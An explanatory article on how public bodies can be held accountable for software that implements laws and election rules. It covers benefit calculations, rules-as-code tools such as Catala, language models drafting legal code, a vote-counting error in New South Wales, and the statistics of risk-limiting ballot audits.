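# Accountability mechanisms for automated systems that implement democratic decisions

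## What accountability requires of an automated system

Accountability mechanisms for automated systems are procedures that let people outside a public body or company find out whether its software does what a democratic decision requires, and get it corrected when it does not. They include hand counts of sampled ballots, mathematical proofs, audits, complaints, court cases and the power to switch a system off. A system's mandate is the democratic decision it implements, which may be a statute, an electoral rule, the result of a vote, or a set of principles that members of the public chose. Its operator is the body that runs the system and can change it.

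Some of these systems run a democratic procedure, such as scanners that read paper ballots and add up the votes. Others carry out what a procedure has already decided. After a parliament passes a benefit law, for example, an agency may write software that calculates who gets how much or, as in Australia's welfare system, cancels payments. The newest kind is the AI model that works under rules chosen by the public. A developer might ask a sample of citizens which draft principles they support, then train a chatbot to follow the most popular ones.

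The three systems differ in how easily people can determine what the right output would have been. Ballots exist apart from the scanner, so people can recount them. A benefit claim also usually has a right answer if the statute is clear and the facts are undisputed. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a model's reply follows a principle such as "treat all groups fairly", so anyone checking the model has to settle that disagreement first.

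### Who answers for software

Officials and politicians use "accountability" loosely, often as a synonym for openness or good government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the term to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court or an audit office, or a single person such as a minister or a journalist.

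Scholars had disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions. Bovens thought it should include the possibility of sanctions, because without it an actor can hand over information without committing itself to anything. But he preferred the word "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish and can still be very effective in securing redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, when an audit office exposes mismanagement, parliament can press the minister, who then presses the heads of the agency.

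Bovens's definition excludes some practices that often pass for accountability, such as publishing documents and consultation. No particular forum has to examine published documents, and consultation gathers views before a decision, whereas accountability in his sense examines conduct afterwards. An AI developer that asks a thousand citizens for principles has therefore obtained something like a mandate, but it has not yet answered to anyone for how its model applies them.

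Bovens defines the actor as a person or an organisation. Software cannot fill that role because it has no duty it could breach and nothing to lose. If a court orders an agency to take its benefits software offline, the agency bears the consequences. A program can print a log, or even a paragraph that reads like a justification, but that output is evidence, and a person or an organisation still has to answer for it.

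At least three parties share responsibility. The legislature answers to voters for the mandate, including any vagueness it left for programmers to resolve. The operator answers for the decision to automate, the interpretation of the mandate built into the software, and the system's results. The supplier answers for whether its product meets the contract, usually only to the operator, because the operator is the only other party to that contract.

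So many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders struggle to tell who did what, and each contributor can blame the others. Bovens called this the problem of many hands. Software adds more contributors. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig's *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence* (2023) divides the making and use of a decision system into eight phases, from the first list of requirements to evaluation in service, each of which may involve different actors. The Council of Europe warns in *Transparency and Accountability*, its guidance on AI in elections, that the number of companies up the supply chain makes it hard for individuals to trace a decision to anyone.

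According to Bovens, courts and administrative forums often get round this problem by holding the organisation as a whole responsible, leaving aside which official did what. That suits automated systems well, because a forum can summon the operator and the operator can change the system. It works only if the operator can get answers from its supplier. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions an Australian applicant who asked how an automated system calculated rental subsidies but got no access to the information, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected by intellectual property. The paper advises organisations that buy such systems to secure the means to audit suppliers or compel information from them.

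### Five requirements and one benefit decision

Bovens's accountability relationship can work for software only if five things are in place. The first two are a mandate and a specification, which give the forum a standard to judge by. The specification must state precisely what the system has to do, in terms that can be compared with its behaviour. The third is an audit trail, the records from which someone else can reconstruct what the system did. The fourth is a reviewer with access to those records and to the system, and the fifth is someone with both the power and the duty to correct the system.

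An invented case shows what each contributes. Under a statute, tenants receive a housing supplement of €300 a month, minus half of any monthly income above €1,000. Child maintenance does not count as income. In March a tenant earns €1,200 and receives €200 in maintenance, so she should get 300 − ½ × (1,200 − 1,000) = €200. The agency's program counts the maintenance as income, so it pays her 300 − ½ × (1,400 − 1,000) = €100.

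Only the mandate makes the €100 wrong. Without the statute's sentence on maintenance, there would be two figures and no reason to prefer either.

The specification should restate that sentence precisely enough for a programmer to build it and a tester to test it. It should list which fields on the claim form count towards income and which do not, and state what a claim with €1,200 in wages and €200 in maintenance must produce. The programmer may have missed an exclusion that the specification lists, and a test against the specification would catch that fault. But the specification itself may omit the exclusion, in which case a program that matches it perfectly would pass a test against the specification alone and still break the law.

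If the agency kept only the final figure, a reviewer would see €100 but could not tell whether a clerk had mistyped the wages, the tenant had declared something else, or the rule was at fault. An adequate audit trail records both inputs, the version of the rules in force that day, the €1,400 that the program counted as income, the award, and any later change by a caseworker.

The reviewer might be a tribunal hearing the tenant's appeal or an audit office examining the whole scheme, and the two tend to have different access. A tribunal may see only the tenant's file, which is enough to establish that this award is wrong. Someone has to query the other files or run test claims through the program to find out whether every tenant with maintenance is underpaid.

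Accountability requires correcting both individual decisions and systemic errors, which are faults in the rules, code or data that affect every similar case. A tribunal can order the agency to pay a tenant her missing €100, but the program will underpay her again in April unless someone changes the rule. To repair a systemic error, an operator needs the technical ability to change the program, the legal authority to reopen old decisions, and a duty to do both even for people who never complained.

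### Outcomes, process and code

A reviewer with access still has to decide what to look at, and the choice determines which faults will show.

Checking outcomes means comparing what the system produced with what it should have produced. A risk-limiting audit does this for an election by comparing the reported result with a random sample of paper ballots. For the housing supplement, an auditor would recalculate a sample of awards by hand or submit made-up claims with known answers. Hauer and colleagues describe the same approach for machine-learning systems, in which the reviewer treats the model as a black box, feeds it artificial inputs and observes its decisions. A major advantage is that the reviewer doesn't need to understand how the system works. But a wrong outcome doesn't show what caused it, and an auditor who forgets to include a claim with maintenance will miss any error in how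 the system handles such claims.

Checking outcomes also requires agreement on what counts as a right outcome. Cobbe and colleagues describe the dispute over an American model that scored defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more than twice as likely as white people to have received a medium or high risk score. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at broadly the same rate. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and in practice no model can satisfy both at once. Until someone specifies which definition applies, the same results can be used to argue that the system passed or that it failed.

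Checking the process means asking how the decision was made. English courts do this when they review officials' decisions. With some exceptions, such as discrimination, they consider whether the process was lawful, not whether the decision was right. They ask whether the official weighed everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts and made the decision personally. Cobbe and colleagues argue that judges can review an automated system in the same way without understanding the model, by looking at which factors its designers selected, what data they trained it on and what went into the particular decision. The decision in the tenant's case would fail on relevance because the program used a factor that the statute excluded. Process checks are weaker where a sound procedure can still produce a wrong result. For example, trained staff with complete paperwork can run a scanner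 that miscounts, and the correct count can then be established only by checking the ballots.

Hauer and colleagues argue that access to source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for checking a system that learns from data. Such a system has two sets of code, one that computes a statistical model from training data and another that applies the model to new cases. The settings that shape the model are usually outside the code, and with some methods even the order of the training data changes the result. Their argument is weaker for a benefit program with hand-written rules, where a competent reader could spot the line that adds maintenance to income. Even then, the reader needs to know that the code they are reading is the code in use. The Council of Europe's 2017 standards for electronic voting address this by requiring certificates that identify what the evaluators examined and include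 safeguards against later modification.

### Records that make a decision reviewable

All of these checks depend on records that somebody had to decide to keep, often years earlier. Cobbe and colleagues call a system's process "reviewable" when the right records are kept throughout the system's life, from people as well as machines. They wrote with machine learning in mind but consider the approach relevant to algorithmic systems in general. The table lists their four stages, using the housing supplement as an example.

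| Stage | Who mainly answers | Records to keep | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Managers | Purpose, impact assessment, contracts | The agency's reading of "income"; its rights to information from the supplier |
| Model building | Developers, with managers' approval | Data sources, design choices, test results | Whether anyone tested a claim with maintenance |
| Decision-making | Managers and the staff who use the system | Inputs, outputs, software version, human changes, actions that followed | Wages of €1,200, maintenance of €200, counted income of €1,400, award of €100 |
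| Investigation | Managers | Audits, findings, repairs, disclosures | What the auditor found and when the agency changed the rule |

Technical proposals tend to miss the commissioning row. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "unwitting opacity", in which the people who design and run a system never think to write down the organisational choices around it. For example, an investigator might find the reason an agency interpreted "income" as it did in the minutes of a meeting, but not in a log file.

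They also insist that the records must show what staff and software actually did. Manuals and workflow charts describe what they are supposed to do, but daily practice drifts from them. A caseworker who is supposed to check every award may approve hundreds without reading them.

Recording everything would be a mistake. A fault can be as hard to find in a mass of undigested logs as in a system kept secret, and detailed files on benefit claimants could harm those claimants if they leaked. Cobbe and colleagues propose testing whether a record is relevant to the forum that will need it, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They largely leave to later research how an agency should apply that test to a given system, and they report no trial of their framework. They also concede that transparency has limited effect without real powers of control.

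### Inspections and complaints

Someone must also have a reason to open the records. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the United States Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, as summarised in Magazinnik's MIT lectures, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, legislators read documents, commission studies, send observers and hold hearings. This approach is active, centralised and expensive. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to monitor agencies. It gives them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and it steps in when they complain.

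McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer alarms because others do the monitoring and a politician who answers a constituent's complaint can claim the credit. They concluded that a Congress which seldom patrols may still hold agencies to account. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, cautioned that whoever raises the alarm also has interests and may misreport what the agency did. Legislators can learn from such reports only if they know something about the informant's motives. Magazinnik, drawing on the political scientist Rachel Potter, also objects that agencies adapt to the procedures meant to control them and can write rules that favour themselves.

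Software changes the balance between alarms and patrols. An alarm depends on somebody noticing the error. The tenant can notice it if her award letter, which the agency designs, lists the €1,400 that the program counted as her income. If the letter gives only the total, she has to redo the calculation herself. A voter is worse off, because she cannot tell from casting her ballot whether the scanner counted it correctly. The Council of Europe similarly notes that when AI interferes with elections, the harm is diffuse and collective, and an individual may be unable to prove any effect on her own vote. Vote counts therefore need scheduled patrols that take place whether or not anyone complains.

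Patrols may also take less time than they used to. The case against them rests on the time they take, since Lupia and McCubbins noted that direct monitoring uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save. An inspector of human caseworkers has to read files one at a time, but one with access to a benefit program can submit ten thousand invented claims in an afternoon, with and without child maintenance, and see which awards are wrong.

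## Turning a law or a voting rule into a testable specification

An inspector who tests a benefit program with invented claims has to know beforehand how much it should pay on each one. An agency's assurance that the program "operates as intended" does not help, because it doesn't specify whose intention counts. The program that underpaid the tenant worked as its programmer intended but still violated the statute.

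*The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a law article on American agencies, describes programmers who built wrong rules into public-benefit systems, mostly by mistake or inattention. Turning a rule into code means answering questions that the legislators never considered, and a programmer without legal training may not notice them.

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues measured how far the answers can diverge in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They chose a speed limit because few laws look simpler. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they gave 52 programmers the same driving data and asked each to write a program that counted violations and issued tickets. The data came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The programmers were computer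 science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. A third group got a written specification, checked by a computer scientist and an attorney, and a spoken briefing on it.

The drive lasted 66 minutes, and the driver rarely exceeded the 55 mph limit and never by more than 10 mph. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the "letter" group issued 498 tickets and the "intent" group issued one. Individual programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*.

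Much of the difference comes from how programmers count offences, a question that a police officer with a speed gun never has to answer. If a sensor records a car's speed once a second and the car is over the limit for twenty seconds, the programmer must decide whether the driver has committed one offence or twenty. She must also decide whether to allow a margin, as officers usually do, and how to treat a car that exceeds the limit on a hill even though the driver set the cruise control correctly.

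The gap between 498 and 1 shows how much an agency leaves undecided when it asks a contractor to "enforce the speed limit". It does not measure how far programmers with identical instructions would disagree, because the groups had different instructions. The researchers cautioned against outsourcing such work, since someone with rule-making authority should make these decisions. The programmers did not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, apart from one who would accept it if she could program in an exemption for herself.

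### From statute to test cases

Writing a specification begins with reading the rule together with everything that modifies it. For the housing supplement, that means the formula, the definition of income, any regulations under the statute and any court rulings.

Next, an official with authority over the scheme should settle what the text leaves unclear and record the reasons, because these choices change what people receive. The supplement depends on "monthly income", which can be read in more than one way. Suppose a tenant earns €2,400 a month for six months and then nothing for six. If income means what she earned in the month of the claim, she gets the full €300 in each month without work. If it means her annual income divided by twelve, the program counts €1,200 for each of those months and pays her €200. (Robodebt, the Australian scheme that claimed welfare debts from many people who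 owed nothing, relied on averaging of this kind.) The formula also has no lower limit. At wages of €1,800 it gives 300 − ½ × (1,800 − 1,000) = −€100, so the programmer needs to know that the award stops at zero rather than becoming a €100 debt.

Some provisions require judgement and can't be reduced to a formula. If the statute also lets the agency disregard income "in cases of hardship", the specification should mark that clause as discretionary, and the program should pass any claim that raises hardship to a caseworker. A programmer who defines hardship as rent above half of income is adding a rule that parliament didn't pass. If the law says the agency "must" cancel a payment, the agency can automate the cancellation, but "may" leaves room for someone to consider the case. A 2022 change to Australian welfare law replaced "must" with "may".

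Only then does the programmer write the code, ideally labelling each part with the provision it implements. Meanwhile testers derive claims and correct answers from the statute and the recorded choices. They should do this without looking at the code, since a tester who copies the programmer's reading will copy any mistake in it. For the supplement, the tests might start like this:

| Claim for one month | Correct result | Fault that the test would catch |
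|---|---|---|
| Wages of €1,000 | €300 | The reduction starts too early |
| Wages of €1,200, maintenance of €200 | €200 | The program counts maintenance as income |
| Wages of €1,800 | €0 | The program records a debt of €100 |
| No wages, after six months at €2,400 | €300 | The program averages income over the year |
| Wages of €1,800, tenant reports hardship | Referral to a caseworker | The program refuses without anyone considering hardship |

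When nobody is sure of the right answer to a complicated claim, testers can compare two versions of it. If the law disregards child maintenance, for example, adding €200 of it to a claim must leave the award unchanged, whatever the award is. Computer scientists call this a metamorphic relation. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes in its survey of work on executable law that researchers have applied such relations to tax software.

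The agency should rerun all the tests whenever the law or the code changes. If parliament raises the €1,000 threshold to €1,100 from July, a tenant with wages of €1,200 should get €250 for July but still €200 for June, even if the agency processes the June claim in August. The agency therefore has to keep the old tests and record the dates each one applies to.

### Statute and code side by side

Agencies often keep the law in one place and the code in another, and few people can read both. *Catala*, by Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), describes the software used to calculate French income tax, which was designed in 1990 and has 80,000 lines in an in-house language and 6,000 in C. Only a handful of experts could audit it. As an alternative, they built Catala, a programming language for "computational law", also called "rules as code". This covers taxes, family benefits, pensions and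 other areas where the law amounts to a calculation and generally leaves little to human judgement.

A Catala file follows the statute paragraph by paragraph, with the code for each paragraph next to its text. A lawyer can check the translation one piece at a time, and when parliament amends a paragraph, the programmer can see which lines to revisit.

Statutes are awkward to program because they usually state a general rule and modify it later, sometimes pages later. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts the profit from selling a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. If a married couple filing jointly made a profit of $400,000, a reader who stopped at the first limitation, a cap of $250,000, would conclude that $150,000 was taxable. The next paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for couples who meet certain conditions, so the whole profit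 may be exempt. A later paragraph withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years, which would make the full $400,000 taxable.

Catala handles this with default logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception displaces it. Logicians write a default as *a : b / c*. If *a* is true and *b* is consistent with the known facts, then *c* follows. Here *a* is that the couple owned and lived in the home for long enough, *b* is that they made no other exempt sale in the past two years, and *c* is that the profit is exempt. The programmer also ranks the defaults to set which takes precedence when several apply at once. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which extends Catala, treats a conflict that the ranking does not resolve as a sign of ambiguity in the statute, and a case that no rule covers as a sign of a gap.

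Translators also have to make some smaller choices explicit. The language counts durations in days, so whoever translates section 121 has to decide how many days make "two years".

Merigoux and colleagues proved that the core steps of their compiler, which turns Catala into ordinary code, preserve the program's meaning. They call the result "correct-by-construction", but the proof starts from the finished Catala program, so it cannot show that the programmer understood the statute.

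Merigoux and colleagues reported finding a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits when they translated the rules. *Closing the Loop* repeats this and attributes the bug to the software of the national family-benefits fund. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, however, Catala matched the official simulator, and the missing rule was in OpenFisca, an open-source model of tax and benefit rules. The accounts disagree about whose software was wrong, which matters for working out whether families lost money, but they agree that translating the law closely exposed a mistake in existing software.

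The tool CUTECat generates test claims for Catala programs. It runs a program on one claim, records which conditions determined the result, and searches for another claim that would take a different path through the code. *CUTECat* (2024) reports generating hundreds of thousands of distinct test cases for French and American laws in less than seven hours of computing time. But if the translator forgot an exception, the code has no path for the tool to find, so CUTECat cannot replace tests derived from the statute.

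### Language models as translators

Translating rules into code carefully by hand takes both legal and programming skill, so researchers have tried using large language models instead. The code these models produce runs much more often than it is correct.

*Closing the Loop* cites an experiment by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, translated French tax law into Catala. The code was syntactically valid 88.8% of the time, which means only that it followed Catala's grammar. In *Time as Structure* (2026), a model wrote Catala programs to recompute dates in 45 legal documents, and 40 of the programs compiled and ran.

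Code that runs can still give wrong answers. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models expressed legal reasoning as code for a solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together. Anthropic's Claude produced no invalid code, yet 25.5% of its classifications were wrong. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which a model translated four short rules into code. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong. One was for a rule about a satellite and the International Space Station. The distance function ignored altitude, so it returned zero metres between a point 400 kilometres up and the ground directly beneath it. The model dated from January 2024, and the researchers expect newer ones to do better.

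Model size makes a large difference. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), models had to turn tax rules and the facts of a case into a logic program without worked examples. Smaller models solved at most a handful of cases, while every larger model solved at least 10%. OpenAI's o3 did better with this method than with any other in the study.

Comparing two versions of the same rule catches some errors. *Time as Structure* compared the Catala results with dates extracted by another part of the system, and one mismatch revealed a duration that had been misread because of scanning errors. But the two versions shared a field in only 19 of the 45 documents. Agreement between versions is also weak evidence that they are correct, since they will match if both use the same misread date.

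These studies use different laws, models and definitions of success, so nobody can combine their results into one error rate for model-written benefit rules. They also leave out much of what an agency needs. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* examined 61 studies and found none that both identified the version of a law in force and translated it into code. An agency has to do both every time parliament amends a statute. For now, the sensible approach is the one the Wolfram researchers recommend, in which the model drafts the code and people check it against test cases until it is right.

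### The Griffith count

Voting rules can have serious faults, even though they seem well suited to specification because they have to produce a winner from any set of ballots. *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting* (Conway, Blom and colleagues, 2016) reports one such fault.

Local councils in New South Wales use the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota of ⌊*v*/(*s* + 1)⌋ + 1 votes, where *v* is the number of votes and *s* is the number of seats. With 10,000 votes and nine seats, the quota is 1,001. Any votes above the quota pass to the next choices on the ballots. If nobody has a quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, and those ballots also pass to their next choices. New South Wales picks the surplus ballots at random, so two counts of the same votes can elect different people.

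The legislation apparently limited the random draw to a winner's ballots from the "last transfer" but never defined the term precisely. The electoral commission's published specification contained two versions of the rule. In its prose, only ballots that took the candidate to the quota were available, but the pseudocode immediately after it, which set out the steps for the programmer, could also include ballots from earlier transfers.

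In the 2012 election for Griffith council, the difference affected a candidate called Paul Rossetto:

| Count | Event | Votes passing to Rossetto |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Surplus from Napoli | 79 |
| 10 | Surplus from Thorpe | 0 |
| 11 | Surplus from Croce | 4 |
| 12 | Hopper drops out; Rossetto passes the quota | 99 |

Under the rule's prose, 99 ballots were available for the next transfer, but the official count used 182 (79 + 0 + 4 + 99). Most of the transferred votes went to Alison Balind, so the larger pool helped her overtake Rina Mercuri, who was otherwise slightly ahead. Conway and colleagues wrote their own counting program and ran it a million times with different random draws. Mercuri, who lost the election, had a 91% chance of winning a seat with 99 ballots available, but only about a 10% chance under the official method.

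Conway and colleagues admit that they might be wrong, because the legislation is vague, the specification is ambiguous and their own code may contain errors. But the 2008 election in Gwydir supports them. The same situation arose there, and the software then in use used the 110 ballots from the last exclusion and ignored 7 from an earlier transfer. The new software applies a different rule and would have used all 117, so the commission would have seen the change if it had run the Gwydir ballots through the new program.

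The commission had paid for checks in which an expert certified that the specification represented the law and a testing company certified that the software represented the specification. Neither noticed that the specification contradicted itself. Conway and colleagues noticed only after spending days trying to reconcile their results with the official ones.

When they reported the fault, the commission made its own announcement and corrected its program in time for the 2016 local elections. It still did not publish the source code. Conway and colleagues checked the 2016 results and found two apparent new errors. The software had excluded the wrong candidate in three separate three-way ties, and in Bland Shire it had rounded a transfer up for the wrong candidate. They guessed that neither error changed who won but could not confirm this without the code. They reported both errors within a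 week of the results, in time for a legal challenge, and had received no meaningful response by the time they wrote their paper.

The random draw also makes bugs harder to detect. In Mosman, a candidate with a 96.8% chance of winning lost through bad luck, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from a bug. Conway and colleagues propose that the commission publish the ballots first and then choose a starting number in public, for example by throwing dice. That number would determine all the later "random" choices, so anyone with the source code could repeat the count exactly.

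### Disputed meanings

Some lawyers doubt that anyone can fix the meaning of a law in advance, because officials and courts keep working it out as new cases arise. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, note that people historically treated legal coding as literal translation and that recent research questions this. Hartzog made the point about enforcement, telling Ars Technica that "you have to be able to predict different circumstances". A police officer who stops a speeding driver and finds a patient on the back seat can wave the car on, but a program can make that exception only if someone has already written a rule for it.

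The objection is persuasive for words like "hardship" and "reasonable", for offences that depend on intent, and even more so for the broad principles that developers write for AI models. It is much weaker for the arithmetic in a benefit formula. Passing cases that require judgment to a person helps only if that person has the time and authority to depart from the program's suggestion. Caseworkers also have to interpret unclear provisions, but a program applies one interpretation to every similar claim, so a single successful challenge can correct them all, provided outsiders know which interpretation it uses.

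In the Australian Capital Territory, the vote-counting software breaks some ties differently from the way the law requires. When several candidates tie for last place, the law requires officials to go back to a round in which all of them had different totals. Suppose A, B and C tie now. One round ago they had 30, 40 and 40 votes, and two rounds ago they had 25, 20 and 22. Under the law, officials must go back two rounds and exclude B, who had the fewest votes then. The software goes back only until one candidate is behind the others, so it excludes A. Conway and colleagues consider the software's method more sensible, and the electoral commission knew of the difference. But B's supporters could reasonably ask whether the commission had the authority to depart from the statute, and a court or the legislature can answer that only if the commission discloses what it did.

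The best reply to the objection is therefore to publish each interpretation with its reasons, its tests and preferably its code, and to let people challenge it. The territory's commission did publish its code, and researchers at the Australian National University found two programming errors in it besides the problem with ties. One made the count succeed or fail depending on whether the number of candidates was even or odd, and the researchers caught it days before a live televised count. The Australian Electoral Commission, which runs federal elections, successfully resisted requests for its code, citing security and the program's commercial value. Conway and colleagues find the commercial argument weak, since they wrote a counting program in only a couple of days. On security, they say experts generally consider programs safer when they are open to public scrutiny.

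Publication works only if someone competent reads what the operator publishes. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2024), in which legally trained participants turned parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code, recommends combining manual and automated checks, but few members of the public could do either. The Australian Capital Territory's plain-language fact sheet on how it counts votes contained two errors that nobody noticed for 15 years.

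## Checking a vote count with a random sample of ballots

Even a published and well-tested counting program can produce a wrong result on election night. The scanner in one polling place may be running a different version, or a technician may have set it up for the wrong ballot layout. Nobody can inspect thousands of machines closely enough to rule this out, so auditors instead check the result by having people read some of the ballots.

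### Why paper comes first

In 2006, Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a standard called software independence. A voting system meets it if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A system can meet the standard even if some faults escape every test, but if one of them changes who wins, evidence that the software could not alter must show the change.

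Paper ballots that voters mark by hand provide such evidence. If a scanner credits a vote to the wrong candidate, the ink stays where the voter put it and people can count it again. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails the standard, because a "recount" prints the same numbers a second time. (Some internet voting systems try to meet it with cryptographic proofs instead.)

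Rivest and Wack also defined a stronger version, in which officials can correct the outcome without holding the election again. Paper ballots allow this only if they are all there and show what the voters chose. Officials can check the first condition by comparing the number of ballots with the number of people who voted. The North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Post-Election Audit Report for the March 3, 2026 Primary Election* (2026) describes such a check in a primary with more than 1.5 million voters. Across the 99 counties that had finished, the differences totaled 100 ballots, and no county was off by more than ten. The second condition is harder to check and is the subject of a long dispute over machines that print ballots for voters.

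### The steps of an audit

In a risk-limiting audit, people examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence stays weak, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand. With a limit of 5%, an audit of a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count. The risk limit is not the probability that the declared winner lost, which also depends on how likely the machines were to get the result wrong.

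Officials begin with a ballot manifest, a list of every container of ballots and the number in each. If box 1 holds 200 ballots and box 2 holds 150, ballot number 301 is the 101st in box 2. Ideally the manifest comes from the election office's own records. A list exported from the voting system could omit a box that the system failed to count, and the auditors would then never draw a ballot from that box.

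Officials also have to commit to the machine totals before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will examine. Otherwise, someone could correct false totals only in the boxes the auditors are about to open. Georgia posted a hash of its file of batch totals on social media for the audit of its May 2026 primary, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). A hash is a short string computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different string, so anyone can confirm that the totals published afterwards are the ones the audit started with.

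Officials next generate a public random number, called a seed. For the November 2026 audit in Pennsylvania, ten state employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream until they had 20 digits (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Officials enter the seed into Arlo, an open-source program that selects the ballots. Outsiders who have the seed and the manifest can repeat the draw.

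People then read the selected ballots, and they sometimes disagree with the machine for innocent reasons. When Kansas audited its close races in November 2026, its elections director attributed every discrepancy to voters who had marked their ballots oddly, for instance by circling a name (HPPR, *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals*, 2026). The people reading the ballots also make mistakes. In one North Carolina county, they found five votes for a candidate when the machine had counted seven, and the state board attributed the difference to human error in a hand count of 4,453 ballots.

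Finally, the auditors calculate whether the sample meets the risk limit. If it doesn't, they draw more ballots and calculate again. The Carter Center, which has observed Georgia's audits since 2020, notes that in the most extreme case this continues until they have examined every ballot. North Carolina's audit instead checks a sample chosen in advance, typically two precincts or other groups of ballots per county. In March 2026, 195 of the 200 groups matched exactly, which is good evidence that the machines counted accurately but doesn't limit the risk of a wrong winner in a close race.

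### Why the auditors stop at 20

The simplest kind of risk-limiting audit is ballot polling, which samples ballots much as an opinion poll samples voters. Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published a widely used version called BRAVO in 2012. Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, had invented risk-limiting audits a few years earlier.

Suppose the machines report 55% of the vote for Alice and 45% for Bob. A randomly drawn ballot has a 0.55 chance of being for Alice if the report is right, and a 0.5 chance if the race was really a tie. A ballot for Alice is therefore 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 times as likely under the reported result as under a tie, and a ballot for Bob is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 times as likely. The auditors start with 1 and multiply it by 1.1 for each Alice ballot and by 0.9 for each Bob ballot. With a 5% risk limit, they stop when the product reaches 1/0.05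 = 20.

A bet can explain the choice of 20. Suppose a gambler starts with €1 and his money rises and falls in proportion to the auditors' number. In a tied race, each draw turns €1 into ½ × €1.10 + ½ × €0.90 = €1 on average, so the game is fair. A gambler who plays a fair game and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning €1 into €20, because a higher chance would make his average winnings larger than his stake. If Bob actually won, the game is worse than fair and the chance is even smaller. A wrong outcome therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing, no matter how often the auditors check their number.

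Logarithms show how long this takes. Each Alice ballot adds ln 1.1 ≈ 0.0953 to the logarithm of the number, and each Bob ballot subtracts 0.1054. If the reported result is accurate, the average gain per ballot is

0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.0050.

The auditors need the logarithm of the number to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.00. It rises by an average of 0.0050 per ballot, so this takes about 600 ballots. A sample of 600 that splits 330 to 270 brings the number to 20.2, whereas a sample of 100 that splits 55 to 45 brings it only to 1.65. The ballots needed vary widely by chance, so one audit might finish after 200 and another might need more than 1,200.

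This calculation doesn't depend on the number of voters, so a town and a country need samples of about the same size for the same percentage margin, as long as the sample is a small share of all ballots. Ballots with no vote for either candidate add no evidence about who won, so auditors need to draw more ballots in a race that many voters skipped.

BRAVO can also waste a lot of work. Suppose Alice won by 52 to 48, a smaller lead than the machines reported. The auditors' number still tends to shrink, because it grows on average only if her true share is above about 52.5%. The auditors will probably have to count every ballot to confirm that she won.

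### Comparing ballots with the machine's records

Auditors need to check far fewer ballots if the scanner records how it read each ballot and officials can find the matching paper. In a ballot-comparison audit, auditors compare each sampled ballot with the scanner's record of it.

One wrong record can add at most two votes to Alice's lead, by counting a vote for Bob as a vote for her. Her reported lead is 10% of the ballots, so at least 5% of the records must be wrong if she did not win. In that case, the chance that *n* randomly drawn ballots all match their records is at most 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 59. In practice, auditors use formulas that allow for an occasional discrepancy. At this margin, they need to check slightly more than 60 ballots if no discrepancy appears.

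The next table applies both calculations to other margins, with a 5% risk limit.

| Reported result | Ballot polling, average sample | Ballot comparison, no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 150 | 29 |
| 55 to 45 | 600 | 59 |
| 51 to 49 | 15,000 | 299 |
| 50.5 to 49.5 | 60,000 | 598 |

If *m* is the margin as a fraction of the votes, ballot polling needs about 6/*m*² ballots and ballot comparison about 6/*m*. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the sample for ballot polling but only doubles it for ballot comparison. The 2026 Kansas governor's race ended with a lead of 11,100 votes out of 1.119 million, just under one percentage point. Ballot polling would have required about 60,000 ballots, and ballot comparison about 600.

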